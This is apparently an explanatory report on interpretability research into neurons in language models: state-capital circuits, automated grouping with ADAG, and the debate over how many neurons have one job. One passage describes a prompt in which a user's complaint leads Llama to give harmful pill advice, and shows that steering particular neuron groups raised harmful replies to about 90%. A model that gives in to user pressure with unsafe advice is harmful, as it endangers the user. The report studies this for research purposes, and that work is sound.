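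Arora and colleagues multiplied this neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, scaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. With the Dallas question, for example, the answer would change from "Austin" to "Texas".

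That is a large effect for one neuron, and it is more convincing because the factors ranged only from 0, which removes the neuron's contribution, to 2, which doubles it. The group tests could reverse and quadruple contributions. The result also holds across many questions, so it doesn't depend on an association with one state.

Like the Qwen neurons that stood in for people's names, this neuron can't store the answers, because its output vector is the same for every question. It seems to push the model towards naming the capital of whichever state other neurons have identified. Without that push, the model often answers with the state instead.

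All 50 questions ask for a capital, so it is less clear whether the neuron's effect is specific to capitals. The neuron might also help with questions about a state's largest city or its governor. Arora and colleagues could test this by scaling the neuron on questions such as "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" and checking whether the answer again becomes "Texas".

### Faithfulness and completeness

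Switching an answer shows that a neuron matters, but not how much of the computation a circuit includes. To measure this, Arora and colleagues used a grammar benchmark and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should score "have" higher than "has". The measure is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

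**Faithfulness** measures how well the circuit works alone. The researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the model's preference remains. **Completeness** measures how much of the preference remains when they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. For both measures, they subtract the preference that remains when all the neurons are at their averages, then divide by the same difference for the intact model.

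Suppose the intact model prefers "have" by 4 points, and by 0.5 with every neuron at its average.

- With only the circuit working normally, the preference is 3.8. Faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.94.
- With only the circuit at its average, the preference is 0.7. Completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.06.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. A circuit could be faithful but incomplete if other neurons performed the same computation.

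Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both measures. This figure counts a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

Using averages helps keep the circuit small. All the sentences in a set follow one pattern, so the average activations still carry what the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and the 200 neurons have to supply only the difference between singular and plural. When the researchers used zeros instead of averages, neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units the researchers tried.

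The test also leaves attention working, which has to carry information from the subject to the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) includes this step in a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons process the subject's number (singular or plural), the head carries it to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there affect the verb. Some of these eight seem to oppose the correct form. The researchers don't consider the circuit the complete mechanism because they found other parts of the model that also carry the number.

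### Why neurons had looked so inefficient

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the source of the grammar benchmark, compared circuits built from the two, and crowdworkers found the features significantly easier to interpret. But according to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit research had used the entries of the MLP's output, m, as its "neurons", which accounts for the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned at the start of this report.

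The entries do so badly partly because a neuron's output vector spreads its effect over thousands of them. If one neuron raises "have" relative to "has", a circuit can keep that effect by keeping the neuron, but a circuit made of entries would need a large share of the 4,096 entries in that layer. Each entry also mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The neurons' scores varied more than the entries' scores and included more extreme values, so a few of the highest accounted for more of the total.

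Changing the unit removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Switching to RelP from a slower method that averages gradients over several steps removed the rest. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models. The crowdworkers' ratings may therefore be weak evidence about MLP neurons.

Neurons don't always do as well as learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 30 prompts from varied text and measured how much of the model's computation each kind of unit accounted for. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. The grammar benchmark tests a single distinction in four fixed patterns, and neurons may do best on tasks like that.

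### Circuits too large to read

A circuit of 200 neurons is tiny compared with the model but still hard for a person to understand, especially when its connections are included. When Arora and colleagues traced how the top 1,000 neurons on the grammar benchmark were connected, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. For the Dallas question, the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some researchers doubt that circuits can explain complex behaviour at all.

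The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand from the Dallas circuit and their other case studies. These neurons are always active, so they reveal little about how the model handles a particular question, but their scores can be high. In a task where the model had to infer a user's gender, one accounted for about 10% or more of the answer's score on average. Excluding them makes the circuit easier to read but leaves out some of what the model uses.

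A neuron's description can also fail to reveal its role. Arora and colleagues had Llama add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP scores depended on the last digit of the sum. The scores of neuron 10677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is chance), but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes mainly when the sum ends in 7, and its description is about years such as 2017, which include that digit.

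These arithmetic roles are unlikely to be chance matches from searching many neurons. The researchers ran the same search for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. They found strong matches only for 2 and 5, apart from one for 4 that was really the neuron for odd and even sums. We would expect this if the neurons track last digits, because the last digit determines whether a number is even and whether 5 divides it. Choosing neurons by their descriptions would have missed most of the last-digit neurons.

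### Automating the grouping and the labels

In April 2026 the same researchers released *ADAG*, which automates most of the work they had done by hand. It has four steps:

1. Trace a circuit for every prompt in a set, using RelP.
2. For each neuron, record which tokens in the prompt drove its activation and which possible answers it made more or less likely.
3. Group neurons whose records are similar.
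4. Have language models describe each group's inputs and outputs, and score the descriptions by how well they predict the records.

The second step uses the whole prompt, which matters because a neuron's activation often depends on distant text. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron in an early layer can also affect a word many tokens later. Looking only at the token where a neuron fires can miss both the distant text that influenced it and its later effects.

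The researchers tested the fourth step on groups they had made by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.779 on average and the automatic ones 0.774. For outputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.648 and the automatic ones 0.812. The automatic descriptions had the advantage of being the best of 20 attempts.

They then ran the whole procedure on the capitals questions, choosing to sort into 64 groups. Setting most groups to zero hardly changed the answer to the Dallas question, but zeroing a few had clear effects.

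| Group set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

The first group has the same effect as the "say a capital" neuron. Without this group, the model names the state. Zeroing the group also changed "Sacramento" to "California" in another question. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model still favours capitals but is less sure of the state. "Oklahoma" fits this too, since it may be the start of "Oklahoma City". These results support the two-step account more strongly than the original steering did, because the researchers set every group to zero instead of choosing a factor for each.

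A simpler method is to give a language model the units' descriptions and ask it to group them. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) reports that this found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. But a language model already knows that Dallas is in Texas, so, like a person, it could form a plausible "Texas" group from loosely related neurons. Zeroing the group's activations would show whether the answer depends on it.

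*ADAG* also examines a problem without a known solution, a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills. In the prompt, the user complains that the model's earlier advice was "ridiculous". Without intervention, 28% of 50 replies were harmful. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the harmful share to 88%, though 21% of the replies became incoherent. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 neurons triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

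Across about 150 variants of the prompt, harmful replies were also more common when the "ridiculous" group contributed more and the "pills safety redirect" group contributed less. The two kinds of evidence agree, so it is fairly likely that these groups help determine whether the prompt succeeds. The labels are less dependable. Removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate of harmful replies to zero, and doubling the group raised it to 38%, the opposite of what the label suggests.

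## The Colorado neuron and the dispute over how many neurons have one job

The state-capitals circuit was fairly easy to follow because Arora and colleagues could pick neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that nearly all neurons in modern models are about that clear. Cammarata started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and now works at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

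In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata puts the share of neurons that the OpenAI project could interpret at 1.7%, by its most generous measure. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) points out that the models, the tools and the criteria all changed, so we can't treat the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a measure of progress.

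The new figure also counts poles, while the old one counted neurons, so a neuron that responds to law at one pole and sport at the other counts as two poles with one job each. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons.

The older view is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published a month after the essay, treats polysemantic neurons as a reason to look for other units.

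### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the example of a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then also to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

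The two explanations imply different relationships among a neuron's triggers. If a model packs unrelated concepts into one neuron to save space, those concepts should rarely occur together, so knowing one would tell us almost nothing about the others. If a neuron's response spreads from one concept to related ones, its triggers should often occur in the same texts. Cammarata's example of a Trump neuron fits the second pattern, because it also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Donald Trump.

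But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Rapeseed leads to broccoli through the cabbage family, but also to cars through biofuel. A chain is much more convincing if the neuron acquired its triggers in that order during training. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow over training and finding this pattern everywhere he has looked. Researchers could also mix the triggers of several neurons into fake lists, as in the *Agaram 2.5B* control, and count how often an agent still finds a plausible chain.

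Much of the essay's evidence comes from image models. The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in the 2014 model InceptionV1, fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now finds that it responds to V shapes, and he lists fox faces and jets of water from fireboats as other triggers. Round shapes drive it in the opposite direction. In 2020, Cammarata and Chris Olah had presented another circuit as an example of superposition, because a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect objects that face the camera. When he cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model, each of the ten covered a broader category, such as curves or rings, rather than a mix of unrelated shapes. When he modernised the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last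 layer became easy to interpret. These results seriously challenge the classic examples, but they may not carry over to language. Curves at different angles shade into one another, so ten neurons can divide them up sensibly, but there are no obvious intermediate cases between "prime factors" and "International Coven", which shared a neuron in Pythia.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models with a different argument. She thinks that models near full capacity compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Compressing them in both places would create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into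 working parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If that count is right, the parts don't need to share neurons, though a method of this kind could miss parts that are active only on very rare inputs. Her argument doesn't imply that each neuron has one meaning, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

### How many neurons a token needs

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In this model, the experts that receive a given token in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by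 only 2.9%.

For a model with a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. That is a small drop after discarding more than nine-tenths of the activations. This is also convenient for anyone describing neurons, because the weak activations are the hardest to describe.

But an average can hide bigger losses on particular tasks. Part of the study is about restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably the kind the "again" neuron produced when both of its dot products were negative. These are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of them. So some weak activations seem to matter for reasoning even though they have little effect on the average loss.

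inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reversed the procedure. The study let the loss rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Seventeen of these were dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons altogether, so the number it needed for each token was about twenty times as high.

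| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families differ partly because some span a much wider range of sizes than others. In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The fixed percentage may slightly exaggerate the growth. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount, and the model has to keep more neurons to stay within the limit.

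These results are compatible with Cammarata's account of what neurons mean. He argues that in a model with more capacity, neurons for particular kinds of car replace a general car neuron. Each token should then need a smaller share of the neurons, but possibly more of them in total. But even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, nobody could read that many labels for each token. Circuits such as the one for state capitals are far smaller because they account for one answer, whereas this test is meant to preserve all of the model's predictions at once.

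The figure of 320 out of 4,096 also excludes the neurons in the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share that the model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others was more efficient, and keeping 12% then limited the rise in loss to 2.9%.

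### Whether the router makes neurons look cleaner

Mixture-of-experts models may be an especially good place to look for neurons with one job. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that using only a few experts at a time pushes both individual neurons and whole experts towards a single meaning. Some experts specialise in tasks as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

These neurons can also look selective because of which tokens the router sends them. If a router sent an expert only tokens from chemistry texts, the top examples for its neurons would all be about chemistry, even if the neurons would also have fired on recipes. To test for this in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models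 came from sorting the tokens.

The result may not apply to Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai has not yet checked in this way. That model's router depends much less on the token it is handling. Cammarata also estimates similar shares of one-job neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models. His 90% figure comes from Qwen3-32B, which is dense, so routing can't explain it. Routing is still a good reason to repeat the detailed tests on a dense model.

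### Grouping activations by their causes and effects

PRISM and similar methods sort the texts that activate a neuron to find its meanings. Tigges and colleagues instead sort the computations the neuron takes part in. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and how later neurons used it. This small network is a subcircuit. They work out what each subcircuit does, then cluster similar ones. Each cluster is a mode of the neuron, meaning one of its roles in the model.

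Modes can connect texts that look unrelated. Cammarata's Titanic neuron appeared to have several unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool didn't show this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Anyone using the method still has to decide what makes two subcircuits similar. The "John" neuron in Llama directly promoted the same name after prompts about password cracking and the Gospels, though different earlier neurons presumably activated it in each case. The clustering would find two modes if it gave more weight to the causes and one if it gave more weight to the effects.

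Most neurons in the Qwen model had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of the neuron's causal effect. When a neuron had several important modes, they were few and the researchers could understand them. They stress that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's *important* activations have a small set of functions that a short description can cover, which is a narrower claim than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

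Clustering can make almost anything look tidy, so the study includes random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, as baselines. Work on BERT in 2021 had found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. A low number of modes is evidence about neurons only to the extent that random directions in the same model have more modes, or modes that are harder to describe.

### Colorado and tornadoes

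One neuron in the study responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for "Tornado". This combination has at least two possible explanations. The two words end in the same three letters, so the neuron's response may have spread from one spelling to another, like that of the "iy" neuron. Colorado also has tornadoes, so the response may have spread from the state to its weather.

Tracing the causes is useful because either explanation would sound reasonable after the fact. If spelling is the cause, the neurons that drive the tornado mode should also respond to words such as "avocado" and "desperado". If weather is the cause, they should respond to "hailstorm" and to reports of storms on the plains without the word "tornado".

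A random sample can also miss a rare mode. If one in 500 of the neuron's strong activations were on tornadoes, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 14% of the time.

Whether the rare mode matters depends on how people use the neuron. With 499 activations for Colorado to every one for a tornado, "Colorado" would be an excellent label on ordinary text. But in a collection of weather reports that mentioned tornadoes 200 times as often and Colorado no more than usual, the ratio would be 499 to 200, so 29% of the activations would be for tornadoes. Researchers could still say the neuron has one main job, because that judgement depends on the text they used to measure each mode's importance.

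The model itself has to cope with such mixtures, because the neuron adds the same output vector in both modes. Tigges and colleagues work through two circuits that resolve mixed meanings. The principle is simple enough to show with made-up numbers. Suppose the Colorado neuron has an activation of 3 in either mode. A second neuron has an activation of 2 in passages about American places, and a third has an activation of 2 in passages about storms. A later neuron for Denver adds the first two activations, subtracts 4 and turns negative results into zero:

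| Passage | Colorado neuron | Places neuron | Storms neuron | Denver neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday in Colorado | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A tornado at sea | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A holiday in Utah | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Another neuron could combine the Colorado neuron with the storms neuron in the same way to promote words about wind damage. The Colorado neuron alone can't distinguish the first two passages, so an observer who watched only that neuron would confuse them, but this causes no error inside the model. In a tornado report about Colorado, both context neurons would be active, and so would both of the later neurons, which is probably the right result.

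### Four tests of a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the descriptions. These agents could run experiments on a neuron before settling on a description, whereas the OpenAI method had asked GPT-4 to summarise a fixed list of examples. The researchers then tested the descriptions in four ways.

The **detection** test gives a judge model the description and asks whether the neuron will fire in a particular passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text. This is a fairly easy test because, as with OpenAI's scores, random text would rarely reveal that a description was much too broad.

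The score would also mean less for a neuron that fired rarely. If a neuron fired in 1% of passages, and the judge misclassified 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, the neuron would have fired in only 16% of the passages the judge picked.

**Mode classification** means telling a neuron's modes apart. A useful score has to beat the score from naming the most common mode every time. For a neuron that responded to Colorado in 499 of 500 cases, that strategy would be right 99.8% of the time without ever identifying a tornado.

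In the **simulation** test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, within the range of strong activations. The researchers remove the neuron, which raises the loss, then put the predicted activations in its place and measure how much of that increase they recover. The predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable increase. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could recover at most 0.008, a score of 73% would mean that the predictions recovered about 0.0058.

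This is probably the most informative result, because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. It resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring, which also replaced real activations with predicted ones. But the 73% applies only to strong activations and to the repairable part of the damage, so it doesn't mean the descriptions capture 73% of everything the neurons do.

The last test is **input synthesis**, in which an agent uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. According to DeepTech深科技, the agent sees only the description, not the neuron's weights or activations. The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must contain real information about the triggers. A description may still be incomplete, since a passage full of references to Colorado could activate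 the neuron more strongly than any text in the collection even if the description left out tornadoes.

Another experiment in Cammarata's essay addresses the main weakness of the detection test. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used the neuron's description to write texts that should activate it and texts that were close in meaning but shouldn't. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate properly, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others.

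The gap is large, and near-misses are a much harder comparison than random text. The 76% also compares well with the results of Huang and colleagues, who counted any activation above zero and found that the best-described neurons in GPT-2 XL fired on 64% of matching inputs. The newer test used a random sample of neurons and required them to fire strongly. Still, about a quarter of the texts that fitted a description did not activate the neuron strongly. The typical description is a good summary of what the neuron responds to, but it leaves out some of the conditions.

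### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on several choices, including where to cut off weak activations and how broadly to define "one thing". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. He included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he doesn't want anyone to treat it as precise.

Whether the Trump neuron counts as having one job depends on the threshold, how broadly the job is defined and how activations are weighted. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 900 of its 1,000 activations are on Trump himself, 60 on MAGA hats and 40 on his relatives. If a neuron has one job when at least 95% of its activations are on the same person or thing, this one fails, because only 90% are on Trump. If the threshold is 80%, it passes. If the job is "Trump and things connected with him", it passes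 at any threshold. A researcher might also weight each activation by its effect on the output. If the activations on hats and relatives had a tenth of the effect of the others, Trump himself would account for 98.9% of the total, and the neuron would pass even the 95% threshold.

All four descriptions of this neuron are accurate, so the figure in "90% have one main job" depends partly on how the researchers define a job. Another team could study the same neurons, agree about when each one fires, and still report 60% or 97%. Cammarata himself gives a figure close to 97%, from small samples, when he looks only at strong activations and asks whether the mixture is arbitrary.

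He argues that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. This is a fair point, but the classification then depends mostly on how we judge whether things are related. A neuron that responds to Colorado and tornadoes counts as orderly if they are linked by geography or spelling, and as tangled if the link is a coincidence. If we define "related" loosely enough, almost every neuron counts as orderly.

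A broad description of a neuron's job must also correctly predict what activates it. If the job is "things connected with Trump", the neuron should fire on the name of his golf club, which can be checked. If it fires on hats and relatives but not on golf clubs, hotels or former cabinet members, then it responds to a list of particular things rather than to the whole category. The experiment with near-misses works in much the same way, and its results support Cammarata's view better than the 90% does.

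Comparisons can also avoid much of the problem, because the definition of a job can be strict or loose as long as it stays the same. If the same agents applied the same definition to GPT-2 XL, comparing the results with Qwen's would show how much clearer the neurons themselves had become and how much the tools had improved. Applying it to random directions and to a model with random weights would show how often the procedure identifies one job where none exists. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

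Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't settle how many neurons have only one job, because a neuron could have many jobs and do them one at a time.

### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

Researchers at Transluce raise a different objection, which would apply even if every neuron had one clear job. In their experience, descriptions of neurons and circuits were not enough to explain complex behaviour. The lab produced the descriptions of Llama's neurons and took part in the study of state capitals, so it has tried this approach more thoroughly than most.

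The Dallas and pills circuits illustrate the problem. Most neurons in the Dallas circuit belonged to no named group, and the label for one group in the pills circuit suggested the opposite of the group's effect. A description of each part doesn't explain how hundreds of parts combine.

Cammarata's answer is to study neurons at a larger scale. His team has had agents examine as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, which map how neurons influence one another and the output. He expects each neuron they understand to make its neighbours easier to understand. This may well work for finding recurring circuits, but it is less clear that it would give a short explanation of why a model gives in to a user who complains, for example, because the explanation might involve thousands of neurons that each contribute a little.

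Neurons can be useful without fully explaining a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The auditor only needed to know where to look and could then test the model directly.
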